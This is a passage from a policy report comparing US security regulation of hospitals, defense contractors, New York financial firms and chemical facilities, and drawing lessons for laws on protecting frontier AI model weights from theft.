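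The office found serious problems at more than 70 of the 207 organisations and opened follow-up reviews of three. Only one of those reviews concerned security. The office had planned more thorough on-site visits but said it could not afford them. When the inspector general reported in November 2024, the office had not audited anyone since 2017.

The number of investigators fell from 130 in fiscal year 2010 to 60 in 2022, then recovered to 91 in 2023. Complaints rose from 11,426 in 2010 to a peak of 51,779 in 2022. Complaints per investigator therefore rose from about 88 to more than 860, although the totals include civil rights complaints, which the same office handles. In 2025 HHS cut staff in New York and California, where employees had negotiated several large HIPAA settlements. The office's former director told Report on Patient Privacy (2025) that she feared the cuts would severely affect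 its cybersecurity work.

By July 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General had recorded three of its four recommendations as implemented, including one to extend audits to physical and technical safeguards. It closed the fourth, on ensuring that organisations promptly fix what auditors find, without any action from the Office for Civil Rights. That office had argued that it cannot force a correction, because the law lets an organisation pay a penalty instead. The inspector general replied that an organisation that pays is still breaking the rule until it fixes the problem. HHS has asked Congress for power to seek court orders, which would give it a way to force corrections.

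### Paperwork and practice

A hospital can buy every product on a list and remain insecure if its staff work around them. Angst, Block and colleagues studied more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013 in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017). They distinguished hospitals that adopted technology substantively, as part of their daily routines, from those that adopted it symbolically, largely to look legitimate. Security spending did less to prevent breaches at the symbolic adopters, and more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The researchers inferred which hospitals were symbolic adopters from traits such as size, age and ownership, without observing staff at work, so the labels are open to question.

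Miller and Tucker's 2011 study found that exemptions from breach notices encouraged hospitals to encrypt, but it found no fall in publicised data losses at the hospitals that did. Losses from internal fraud and missing equipment increased. Encryption doesn't stop fraud by employees who are allowed to read the records, and hospitals that rely on it may become careless in other ways. Encryption may still have made some of the lost data useless to thieves, which a count of incidents would not measure.

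Neither study tested the Security Rule itself, and almost every hospital came under the rule at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. The audits offer more direct evidence, and they suggest that organisations with a duty to produce documents don't reliably produce them. In many cases the inspector general found that organisations had made negligible efforts to comply, even though, according to the enforcement office, they were willing participants audited on only a few items.

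### What would last in a rule for weights

HHS argues that the core of its 2003 rule has lasted. Current security guides still tell organisations to manage risks, limit access, review activity on their systems, train staff and plan for emergencies. The proposed rewrite would add duties to keep an inventory and test defences, which are already part of security practice and would probably also last. A developer will need to know where its weights are whatever hardware it uses. How it meets such duties will change much sooner.

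| Duty likely to last | Detail likely to date |
|---|---|
| Keep a current record of every copy of the weights and every system that can read them | A list of the storage systems that the record must cover |
| Give access only to the people and programs that need it | A particular login technology |
| Limit and monitor the data that leaves systems holding weights | A daily limit in gigabytes |
| Have independent experts attack the defences, and fix what they find | A fixed list of attacks to try |

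A limit in gigabytes might work well until engineers learned to compress the model. Fixed testing intervals can also become outdated. A yearly test may suit a hospital whose network changes slowly, but an AI developer could build a new cluster and move its best model there between tests. It would be better to require a test after any major change to the systems that hold the weights, and at least once a year.

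Durable wording does not guarantee security, however. The duty to analyse risks is among the parts of the Security Rule that have aged best, yet organisations have repeatedly failed to carry it out. If a legislature wrote only the left-hand column into law, the statute would rarely need amending, but developers could satisfy it by doing very little. The legislature would also need to put the details somewhere easier to revise and require the regulator to revisit them by a set date, because HHS had the power to update its rule every year but rarely used it.

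Some of the reasons for HHS's caution do not apply to frontier developers. Mitch and colleagues conclude that prescriptive standards can work well where organisations run similar systems, as payment card companies do. Frontier developers resemble one another far more than a rural clinic resembles a hospital chain, and they can all afford security specialists. They are also few enough for a regulator to inspect them all, although the inspectors would need rarer skills than HHS's. HHS could never inspect the million organisations it regulates.

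Developers would still sometimes have good reasons to depart from a listed control. The EU's Code of Practice always requires an equivalent in its place, whereas HIPAA requires one only where reasonable. A weight-security law could also make each exception expire after a year. A developer that had shown that isolating its research network was impractical would then have to show that it was still impractical with current technology, or lose the exception.

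## The move of defense contractors from attestation to certification

Like HHS, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War) oversees far more organisations than it could inspect, with at least 200,000 suppliers. But it is also their customer, so it can write security requirements into its contracts and refuse to buy from companies that don't meet them. For years it mostly accepted companies' own statements that they met the requirements.

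### The clause and its 110 requirements

The main contract clause is DFARS 252.204-7012, part of the department's purchasing rules. It protects controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified, such as engineering drawings of weapon parts. According to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, contractors that hold CUI must provide "adequate security", report cyber incidents and pass the clause on to certain subcontractors.

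The clause also explains what "adequate" means, which the FTC never did. It requires a contractor's own systems to meet SP 800-171, a publication of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The version in force lists 110 requirements, such as using multi-factor authentication, encrypting CUI on mobile devices and limiting failed login attempts. This duty is prescriptive but loosely worded in places. For example, NIST did not say how many failed login attempts to allow.

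Contractors have had to meet these requirements since 2017, but nobody normally checked before the department signed a contract. In July 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors had not consistently put the requirements in place. The auditors found weak passwords, known but unfixed vulnerabilities, and systems without multi-factor authentication. *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 review in which the same office found that all ten research contractors it examined had violated the NIST standard. Ten companies is a small sample, and a company can violate the standard by missing one of its 110 requirements. The 2019 findings are more worrying because the missing controls were basic.

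### Levels, scores and deadlines

The department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2019. It kept the NIST requirements and added a way to check them. Companies complained about the cost and complexity of the first version, and the department cut the number of levels from five to three. The rule that created the programme took effect on 16 December 2024, according to the Federal Register (2025), and a second rule let the department put CMMC into contracts from 10 November 2025.

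| Level | What the contractor holds | What it must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Routine contract information that isn't public | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | The contractor or an accredited private assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI in high-priority programmes | The same 110, plus 24 requirements from SP 800-172 | Government assessors, every three years |

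At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. An outside assessor at Level 2 reads the company's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests some of the controls.

A company starts with 110 points at Level 2 and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on how much the gap matters. The lowest possible score is minus 203. A company with at least 88 points can get a conditional certificate if its remaining gaps are minor, and then has 180 days to close them. Under the old system, contractors wrote their own plans for fixing gaps and set their own deadlines. The 180-day limit also makes CMMC stricter than the HIPAA Security Rule, whose exceptions never expire.

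### Phase 2 did not begin

The department planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. In Phase 1, which began in November 2025, contractors could assess themselves. From 10 November 2026, Phase 2 would have required many companies that handle CUI to pass an outside assessment. Level 3 assessments were due to follow in 2027, and full coverage in 2028.

On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase 2 and all later phases. Its purchasing officials may now ask only for self-assessments, and an order of 3 September requires them to remove outside assessments from existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. The 110 requirements still apply, and the department says it will enforce them through self-assessments and some government-led checks.

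The department gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The steps include clearer marking of CUI and perhaps a narrower restart of Phase 2, but these were options that nobody had approved, according to Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a security company's summary of the reporting. Phase 2 was still on hold when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on 18 November, eight days after it should have begun (MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*).

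Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wrote in July that the programme was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the supplier base quickly (quoted in Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). She later added that "compliance doesn't equal security" and that an assessment shows only where a company stands on one day. Both criticisms are fair, but they also apply to self-assessments, which the department now relies on more than before.

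### Assessors and costs

There probably weren't enough assessors for Phase 2. By March 2026, 103 firms could assess contractors, and companies held 1,074 Level 2 certificates, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026) by Secureframe, a compliance-software company. Secureframe compares the certificates with an industry of 200,000 to 300,000 organisations, which exaggerates the shortage because most of them would need only Level 1. In its 2024 rule, the department expected that about 77,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment. Because certificates last three years, each of the 103 firms would have to do about 250 assessments a year. The Government Accountability Office had warned that the department had not shown its assessors could meet demand, and that solving the problem with waivers would undermine the programme's purpose.

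The official cost estimates differ widely because they cover different expenses. The department put a small company's first outside assessment at about $102,000, of which about $31,000 would go to the assessor. It assumed that the company already met the 110 requirements, as its contracts had obliged it to for years. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that supports small firms, included many more expenses and estimated $593,800. The department cited the SBA's figure when it announced the pause.

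But the SBA also estimated that a company that assesses itself would spend $388,600, so by its figures about two-thirds of the cost remains after the pause. Most of that money pays for software, equipment and staff, which a company needs to meet the requirements whoever checks them. This is still a lot for a small firm. One witness at the November hearing said his five-person company had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, repairs and an assessment.

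The pause gives a rough indication of how much the certification requirement added to security spending. Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments, surveyed contractors that summer. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that about 20 per cent had paused spending on certification, while at least 75 per cent reported no change in each category of broader security spending. Most of the spending prompted by the prospect of an outside check may therefore have gone to the check itself. But companies may have already bought what they needed, or expected Phase 2 to return, and contractors who answer an assessor's survey may be unusually keen on assessment.

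Large contractors are still putting some pressure on their suppliers to get certified. In April, a missile unit of L3Harris asked its suppliers for proof of certification by 30 July, and the department's order did not require it to drop that request. In Redspin's survey, only about 11 per cent of subcontractors said the companies above them had paused their CMMC requirements.

### When contractors' word was false

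Contractors who attest falsely risk a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. Under the Act, the government can recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly made a false claim for payment. An employee or anyone else who knows about the fraud can also sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

The largest cybersecurity settlement so far came in November 2026, when ILC, which makes aerospace equipment, agreed to pay $13 million. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026), the government alleged that consultants had told ILC that dozens of controls were missing, that the company had no proper security plan, and that its scores under the NIST method would have been minus 59 and 21 had it calculated them. ILC's former director of security, who says he raised the problems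 internally first, brought the case and will receive $2.35 million. ILC settled without admitting liability, according to Starks's *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (2026).

Another company, MORSECORP, did admit the facts. It had reported a score of 104 to the government. A consultant later told it that the true score was minus 142, but it did not correct the record until after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million (Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*). Government assessors gave a third company, LOGZONE, a score of minus 170, and it settled for $507,144.

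Both large and small suppliers have settled. Raytheon and two related companies paid $8.4 million to settle claims involving 29 contracts and subcontracts, as Alston & Bird reported in 2025, while a machining business in Illinois paid $421,234 over how it protected drawings for parts (Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*). Arnold & Porter counts 17 settlements since the Department of Justice began its campaign against this kind of fraud in 2021. Ten of them concern the clause described above, and whistleblowers started 11.

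These settlements show that some contractors' claims about their security were badly wrong. They can't show how common this is, because investigators did not choose the companies at random and most companies in the industry have never had an outsider check their score. The 2019 and 2022 reviews suggest that the problem goes well beyond 17 companies, but they were too small to measure how common it is.

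The False Claims Act would be useful for protecting model weights because the government can act on a company's false statement without waiting for a theft, and because well-informed employees have a financial reason to come forward. An engineer who knows that an AI developer has lied in its framework under California's SB 53 has to leave any lawsuit to the attorney general. If the same lie were in a federal contract, the engineer could bring the case and might receive millions of dollars.

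The 110 requirements are also specific, so a judge can determine whether a contractor met them, for example by using multi-factor authentication. The FTC's order against LabMD failed because it lacked that specificity.

### Why contractors are still on Revision 2

DFARS 252.204-7012 originally required contractors to follow the version of SP 800-171 in effect when the department invited bids, so a new version would apply to new contracts from the day NIST published it.

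In May 2024 NIST was about to publish Revision 3, which regrouped the 110 requirements into 97 and left blanks for each agency to fill in, such as the number of failed logins to allow. Days before it appeared, the department issued a class deviation, an order that changes a clause across many contracts, and fixed the requirement at Revision 2. It wanted to give contractors time for a more orderly transition. It also had practical reasons, because the scoring method and the draft CMMC rule were both built on the 110 requirements of Revision 2, and assessors could hardly certify contractors against one version while their contracts required another.

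More than two years later, contractors are still on Revision 2. The government's regulatory agenda listed a rule to adopt Revision 3 with a placeholder date of July 2026, but the department had not published it by late August. In October, adopting Revision 3 was still among the task force's options. The agencies that write the general federal purchasing rules have proposed a similar duty for contractors to civilian agencies, based on Revision 3, so a company that sells to both defense and civilian agencies might have to satisfy both versions. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* lists outdated standards among the department's reasons for suspending Phase 2.

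The department tried citing the latest version of a standard automatically and citing a fixed version, and both caused problems. With automatic updates, NIST could change the terms of thousands of future contracts at once, even though it doesn't manage those contracts or train the assessors. With a fixed version, the department has to write a new rule for every revision, which is easy to postpone. The CMMC rule itself has to name a particular edition, as federal regulations that incorporate outside documents generally must. Where the law allows it, a legislature could make each new version apply automatically after a transition period of, say, 18 months, unless the regulator objected, so the law would stay current even if officials did nothing.

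A handful of frontier developers could move to a new version of a security standard much faster than 77,000 defense contractors could. But the standard would probably also change more often, and the regulator would have to update its checklists and retrain its assessors after each revision.

### Level 3 and foreign states

Most of the argument about CMMC concerns Level 2, which covers ordinary good security. The department knows that foreign states are trying to steal from its suppliers, and multi-factor authentication makes that harder. But Level 2's 110 requirements were not designed to stop a leading intelligence service that is determined to get in.

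Level 3 comes closer because it draws on SP 800-172, which NIST wrote for information at risk from "advanced persistent threats", well-resourced attackers who keep trying over a long period and usually work for states. The department took 24 requirements from it, including a round-the-clock security team, regular searches for intruders already past the defences, and a penetration test at least once a year. Government employees do the assessment, partly because few private firms would know what to look for. The department expected about 1 per cent of contractors to need Level 3.

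Even Level 3 requires a set of controls without guaranteeing that any particular attacker will fail. Contractors must isolate parts of their systems but may do this with software, whereas RAND's proposals for SL5 include completely isolated networks. No one has established which of RAND's levels a Level 3 company would reach. Because the suspension covers Level 3 too, there is no record of how well Level 3 works across an industry.

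### AI developers as defence suppliers

A frontier developer could pass a Level 2 assessment without protecting its weights any better. CMMC covers systems that handle the government's information. The weights of a commercial model belong to the developer and normally aren't CUI, so the developer could build a small, well-protected system for its defense work and keep the weights on other systems outside the assessment's scope.

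Congress has tried to fill this gap. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law on defence policy, directs the department to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys. The section is generally read as covering model weights and the risk of theft, and as directing the department to build on existing schemes such as CMMC. The department was due to send Congress a progress report in June 2026, a month before the department suspended much of CMMC. It is unclear how far the framework has progressed. The section places no duty on developers until the department writes the framework into its contracts.

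In October 2026 the department also asked an advisory board to study how to bring more commercial AI onto its classified networks, including whether one security approval could serve several parts of the department (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*). Strict rules on those networks would protect the government's copy of a model but not the developer's own copies.

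One advantage of contracts over legislation is that the buyer can pay for what it requires. A defence official said that contractors would pass the cost of CMMC on to the government (Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025)). Passing on the cost of securing model weights would be good, because a higher contract price is one way for the public to pay for its own protection.

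The contract price would have to be high enough to cover the developer's losses, though. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Even if such a contract were pure profit, it wouldn't cover the roughly $330 million that the hypothetical developer in the earlier example would lose by spending the amount on security that was best for everyone, or make up for any delay to its research.

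A company that makes missile parts may have no other customer, so it has to accept the department's terms or close. Frontier developers have many other customers. In early 2026 Anthropic refused the department's terms for using Claude, and the department responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was about the model's uses, not its security, but it showed that a developer may refuse the department's terms even when the consequences go well beyond one contract.

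The department also doesn't want to lose these suppliers. It suspended Phase 2 largely because it feared that the requirements were driving innovative companies away, and most of those companies are easier to replace than a frontier developer. Its officials would be under great pressure to waive a security requirement that kept the military from using the best available model.

The government would have more buying power if every federal agency set the same condition, as RAND has suggested with a security authorisation for models in federal use. Google and Microsoft, which sell the government many other products, would find such a condition harder to refuse than a company that sells only AI. The condition would probably work best for moderate improvements that a developer was already close to making, such as tighter limits on who can copy the weights. A developer with very poor security would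 have to spend the most to qualify, so it would have the strongest reason to give up the contract and leave its weights exposed.

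## New York's mix of fixed controls and risk assessment for financial firms

An insurer needs a licence from New York's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) to do business in the state, so it can't opt out of the department's rules the way a frontier developer can turn down a defense contract. In 2017 NYDFS issued a cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, for the thousands of banks, insurers, lenders and other firms it supervises. Part 500 fixes some controls for every firm and leaves the rest to the firm's assessment of its own risks. According to NYDFS's presentation *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024), Part 500 became the model for the FTC's Safeguards Rule and for model laws on insurers and non-bank lenders.

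### What the rule fixes and what the firm decides

NYDFS rewrote much of Part 500 in November 2023. *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (NYDFS, 2023), the official text, shows the deleted 2017 wording alongside the new. The main duties now divide roughly as follows.

| Fixed by the rule | Left to the firm's risk assessment |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication for anyone who uses the firm's systems | The overall design of the security programme |
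| A penetration test every year, from inside and outside the network | How often to scan for known weaknesses, and which to fix first |
| A yearly review of who has access, and prompt removal of people who leave | How to monitor what authorised users do |
| Notice to NYDFS within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom | What security to demand from suppliers |
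| A yearly statement on compliance, signed by the firm's top executive and its head of security | What the independent audits of the largest firms examine, and how often |

Some of the fixed duties still leave room for judgement. Encryption and password policies must meet "industry standards", which the rule doesn't name. This lets the requirements change with industry practice, whereas the defense department has to rewrite its requirements for each new NIST revision. However, each firm has to work out which standards count.

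The heaviest duties apply to "class A" companies. These have at least $20 million in annual revenue and, together with their affiliates, either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in revenue. They must monitor administrator accounts, detect unusual activity on their computers, collect security logs in one place and arrange independent audits. The auditors may be employees if managers don't influence their decisions.

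A firm can skip many of the controls, including encryption and penetration tests, if it has fewer than 20 employees and contractors, less than $7.5 million in revenue or less than $15 million in assets. Meeting any one of these limits is enough, so a firm with 19 people qualifies however much money it handles. Exempt firms must still assess their risks, report incidents and file the yearly statement.

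### How multi-factor authentication became compulsory

In 2017, Part 500 required firms to choose "effective controls" against unauthorised access based on their risk assessments, and listed multi-factor authentication as one option. It was compulsory only for people who reached a firm's internal network from outside, and the firm's head of security could approve an equally secure alternative in writing. Small exempt firms didn't need multi-factor authentication.

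The insurance agent Healthplex moved to Microsoft's Office 365 in 2021 without setting up multi-factor authentication for web access, according to Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement*. An intruder got into a mailbox with more than 100,000 emails, which contained personal and health information about tens of thousands of consumers. NYDFS treated the gap as a violation of the remote-access clause and fined the company $2 million in August 2025. The clause referred to "internal networks", which describes a server in an office better than email in a supplier's cloud. Because Healthplex settled, no court had to decide whether the clause covered cloud email.

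The 2023 amendment largely removed that doubt. It requires multi-factor authentication for anyone who uses any of a firm's information systems, including employees in the office. Exempt firms now need it for remote access and for most accounts with administrator powers. A firm's head of security can still approve an alternative but must review it at least once a year. The amendment also removed text messages, which NYDFS had listed in 2017, from the rule's examples of a second factor.

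Firms had until November 2025 to comply, more than three years after NYDFS began the revision. According to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Finalizes Amendments to Cybersecurity Regulations* (2023), the department acted partly because attackers had become more sophisticated and more controls were available at a reasonable cost. It tightened other controls in the same way. In 2017 a firm with effective continuous monitoring could skip the annual penetration test, but now it can't. NYDFS first left several controls partly to firms' judgement, then made them compulsory once they were affordable. HHS has proposed doing the same for hospitals but hasn't done it.

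The risk-based duties can adapt to new threats faster than the fixed controls, because a firm must update its risk assessment whenever a change in technology materially alters its risk. In May 2026 NYDFS published guidance that cited the release of frontier AI models as an example of a development that may call for stronger defences. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance “in a heightened cybersecurity environment”* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's Mythos model may have been part of the reason. The regulator has also told banks and insurers that they may need to update their risk assessments because of a powerful new model, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. NYDFS did all this without amending its regulation. But the practices in the guidance are only advice, and a firm may conclude that it doesn't need them.

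### Penalties and false certificates

| Company | Penalty | Main failures alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Healthplex, August 2025 | $2 million | No multi-factor authentication on web access, late notice, false certificates |
| Delta Dental, April 2026 | $2.25 million | Files kept too long, late notice, no adequate plan for incidents |
| Order Express, August 2026 | $250,000 | Inadequate risk assessment |
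| Rocket Mortgage and Nationstar, November 2026 | $6.75 million | Late notice, failure to protect customers' data |

The figures for Rocket and Nationstar come from *Rocket Mortgage pays $6.75M to NYDFS over alleged cybersecurity lapses* (Appel, 2026). In the Delta Dental case, attackers exploited a flaw in a file-transfer tool before a patch was available. The company could hardly have fixed the flaw, but it had lengthened the tool's default storage period, according to Hunton's *Delta Dental Agrees to $2.25 Million Settlement with NYDFS*. The attackers took about 60,000 files, some of which the company might have deleted had it kept the default. Delta Dental knew of the incident in June 2023 and told NYDFS in December.

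NYDFS can also penalise a firm for a poor risk assessment. Order Express, a money transmitter with the small-firm exemption, suffered a ransomware attack in September 2022 and reported it on time. National Law Review's *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter* describes allegations that the company's yearly assessment didn't sufficiently consider its particular cyber risks or whether its existing controls worked, and that its security programme was inadequate because it was based on that assessment. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) points out that the exemption was never meant to excuse firms from knowing their own risks. NYDFS found the fault only after the attack, and almost four years passed before the penalty.

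A breach violates Part 500 only if the firm's non-compliance led to it, but a false compliance certificate is a violation even without a breach. Healthplex's certificates from 2018 to 2022 claimed full compliance, according to Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail*. The company violated one section of the rule by lacking the required authentication and another by falsely certifying full compliance. As the rule reads, NYDFS doesn't have to prove that executives knew a certificate was false, although intent affects the penalty. The False Claims Act, by contrast, requires proof that a defense contractor acted knowingly.

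Under the 2017 rule, firms could only certify that they were in compliance. Since the amendment, a firm that fell materially short can instead file an acknowledgment that lists each section it failed to meet and gives a timetable for fixing the problems. Filing one means admitting to violations, but NYDFS must consider good faith and cooperation when it sets a penalty, so the penalty should be smaller than for a false certificate. The department also gets a list of weaknesses to follow up on without having to search for them.

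### Evidence and objections

These cases are poor evidence of whether Part 500 improved security. NYDFS penalised the firms after incidents, and firms that complied and avoided trouble don't appear in the record. The rule's popularity with other regulators doesn't prove that it improved security either, since they may have copied it because it was the first. Data Protection Report argues that many companies care more about the reputational and legal costs of an attack than about regulatory minimums. If so, the rule matters mostly for firms like Healthplex, which did less than the minimum. Researchers could learn more by comparing incidents at firms just above and just below the exemption limits, because both groups must report them.

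Industry objected mainly to the burden. Mondaq's *NYDFS Finalizes Second Amendment to Its Cybersecurity Regulation* calls many of the 2023 changes "onerous" for many firms. NYDFS revised its proposal after comments and phased in the new duties over up to two years. But Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023) says NYDFS remained "resolute" about a set of standards for larger companies.

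### NYDFS as a regulator of frontier AI

The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, places its AI oversight office within NYDFS, under the superintendent who enforces Part 500. The office can charge large developers for its running costs, which would help it pay for specialists.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the department's rulemaking power broad, but the examples in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) are further reporting or publication requirements. The office probably can't use this power to write a rule like Part 500 for model weights. The Act requires large developers to follow the security practices in their own frameworks but lets them choose those practices. A rule requiring multi-factor authentication would therefore arguably create a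 new duty, and a developer could challenge the rule in court.

The office would have a stronger legal basis for specifying what a description "in detail" must contain. Subject to the Act's redaction clause, it could require each developer to state how many people can copy its weights and whether a second person must approve. Governor Hochul complained that the first version of the Act imposed obligations "without adequate specificity", and such a rule would add some detail. If the office wanted power over the controls themselves, it could ask for it in the annual report it must send the governor and legislature from 2028.

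Part 500 could also apply to model weights, though this is unlikely. It protects business information whose disclosure would materially harm a licensed firm, and a developer's weights seem to fit that description. A developer that needed a New York licence, perhaps to move customers' money, might therefore have to protect its weights. In practice, it would probably avoid this by having a subsidiary with separate systems hold the licence.

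NYDFS would have less power over developers than it has over banks. Even the $6.75 million Rocket settlement is about 2 per cent of the $330 million that the hypothetical developer would lose by spending what was best for everyone. Financial firms have a stronger reason to cooperate because they need the department's licence. A large frontier developer only has to file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the office's costs.

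### Dividing the controls for model weights

A legislature that wanted to copy Part 500 could fix the controls that are already affordable and easy to inspect, and leave the others to assessment until they mature. For weights, it could reasonably fix these now:

- multi-factor authentication for everyone who can reach the weights
- approval by two people before anyone copies them
- removal of access on the day an employee leaves
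- a current inventory of copies, with deletion of those no longer needed
- notice to the regulator within 72 hours of any unauthorised access to the weights, whether or not anyone is hurt
- a yearly certificate signed by the chief executive and head of security, with the option of admitting gaps

Anthropic already says it requires two people to authorise access. The notice and the certificate would be a small burden on developers, and officials would learn much more from them than they do under the RAISE Act.

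Isolated research networks, protection against tampered hardware and the depth of staff vetting are better left to risk assessment for now, because they are expensive or unproven and the right design may differ between developers. Once one developer had shown that an isolated network was workable, the regulator could require the others to build one. Under Part 500, multi-factor authentication took more than eight years to go from an option to a near-universal requirement. That would be far too slow for AI, so the law should set a date for each review.

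Two other features of Part 500 would need to change for AI developers. It lets a firm's own head of security approve alternatives to some controls, which is understandable when a regulator supervises thousands of firms. With only a few developers, the regulator could approve each alternative itself. Part 500 also sorts firms by size, but a small company could train a model worth stealing. Model capability would be a better basis for the stricter tier than headcount or even revenue, which the RAISE Act uses.

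The larger difficulty is that financial firms mostly face criminals. Multi-factor authentication can stop a thief with a stolen password, but not an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service, who can pass the checks. NYDFS also receives incident reports from thousands of firms and can see which failures recur. The few frontier AI developers would produce too few reports to reveal a pattern, and a capable state's methods might never appear in a report.

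The fixed controls would therefore help most against criminals and careless access, and the developer's own assessment would have to address attacks by states. Part 500 defines a risk assessment as covering risks to consumers, other organisations and critical infrastructure as well as to the firm. A law on weights should copy that definition, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on outsiders. But the definition doesn't settle how much a firm must spend to protect them.

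Officials would also have to judge whether the assessment was right. NYDFS could fault Order Express for leaving its particular cyber risks out of its assessment. But if a developer submitted a long, expert assessment that underestimated what a foreign intelligence service can do, a state financial regulator would struggle to find the mistake, because much of the relevant evidence is classified.

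## Performance standards for chemical facilities

From 2007 to 2023, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to judge whether security was good enough at thousands of sites that held dangerous chemicals. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), each high-risk site wrote its own security plan, and DHS approved or rejected the plan against 18 performance standards. A performance standard describes what security should achieve and leaves the choice of measures to the site. CFATS was therefore a plan-based duty that also required the regulator's approval.

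### From chemical inventory to approved plan

The rules listed more than 300 "chemicals of interest", such as ammonia and chlorine, which terrorists could release, steal or sabotage. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, describes the procedure:

1. Within 60 days of acquiring a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, a facility filled in an online survey called a Top-Screen.
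2. DHS used the answers to decide whether the facility was high-risk. If it was, DHS put it in one of four tiers according to its vulnerability, the consequences of an attack and the threat of one.
3. The facility then had 120 days to submit an assessment of its weaknesses and a security plan.
4. DHS analysts reviewed the plan, and inspectors visited to compare it with the site.
5. Once DHS approved the plan, the facility had to carry it out, including any improvements it had promised.
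6. Inspectors generally returned within 12 to 18 months, and were then supposed to visit every two years. A facility that ignored their findings risked civil penalties.

The regulation, as published on FindLaw, required the plan to address every weakness identified in the assessment and explain how the facility's measures would work against particular kinds of attack, such as a vehicle bomb. Nuclear regulators go further and describe the attacker that a site must defeat.

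In 2023 about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities were in the high-risk group. They had little in common except their chemicals. In a 2020 podcast, GAO explained the need for flexible standards by comparing an oil refinery in Texas with a corner store in rural Iowa.

The tiers depended on self-reported data, and GAO estimated that more than 2,700 facilities had misreported how far a toxic release could endanger people, according to Senate testimony by Anderson (2019). HSToday's *DHS Should Take Actions to Measure Reduction in Chemical Facility Vulnerability* reports that DHS later introduced checks on the data.

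### The ban on requiring particular measures

When Congress ordered DHS to create the programme in 2006, it barred the department from rejecting a plan "based on the presence or absence of a particular security measure". The regulation (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013) repeated the ban but added that DHS could reject a plan that did not meet the performance standards.

DHS could, for example, reject a plan because nobody would notice an intruder at the back gate, but not because the plan had no camera there. The facility could then choose a camera, a guard or an alarm. DHS had to explain the deficiency in writing and consult the facility, which then submitted a new plan by a deadline.

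DHS could still reject a facility's security plan, but it had trouble telling facilities what it would approve. Chemical Facility Security News (2014), a specialist blog, complained that people interpreted the ban as stopping DHS from telling facilities which measures would meet the standards. It credited Congress with working around the problem in a 2014 law.

The ban probably slowed a programme that was already struggling. At a hearing reported by The Washington Times (2012), a congressman told the secretary of homeland security that DHS had not approved any of more than 4,000 submitted plans by the end of 2011. Facilities had to carry out their plans only after DHS approved them, so the backlog also postponed that duty.

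### One standard, from its text to the site

The cyber security standard required facilities to "deter cyber sabotage", including by preventing unauthorised access to important business systems and to critical process controls, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and valves. In 2009, DHS published guidance that suggested practices under nine headings. Under one of these, access control, it recommended giving people only as much access as their jobs require.

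DHS then sorted facilities into levels by how much their dangerous chemicals, or the security around them, depended on networked computers. It expected more of facilities at each higher level.

| Dependence on networked computers | Share of facilities, 2020 estimate | What DHS looked for before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 76% | Security policies, access control, password management, incident reporting and training |
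| Partial | 20% | The above, plus regular audits, a record of how the systems fit together and where they are vulnerable, and a system for responding to cyber incidents |
| Significant | 4% | All of the above, plus network monitoring, limits on remote access, backup power and disaster recovery plans |

A company that stores chlorine in tanks whose valves are controlled entirely by computer would fall into the highest group. In its plan, the company might let only two engineers change the valve settings, block all connections to the valve controls from outside the site, and commit to installing network monitoring within six months. DHS would review these measures, approve the plan and later check that the monitoring was running.

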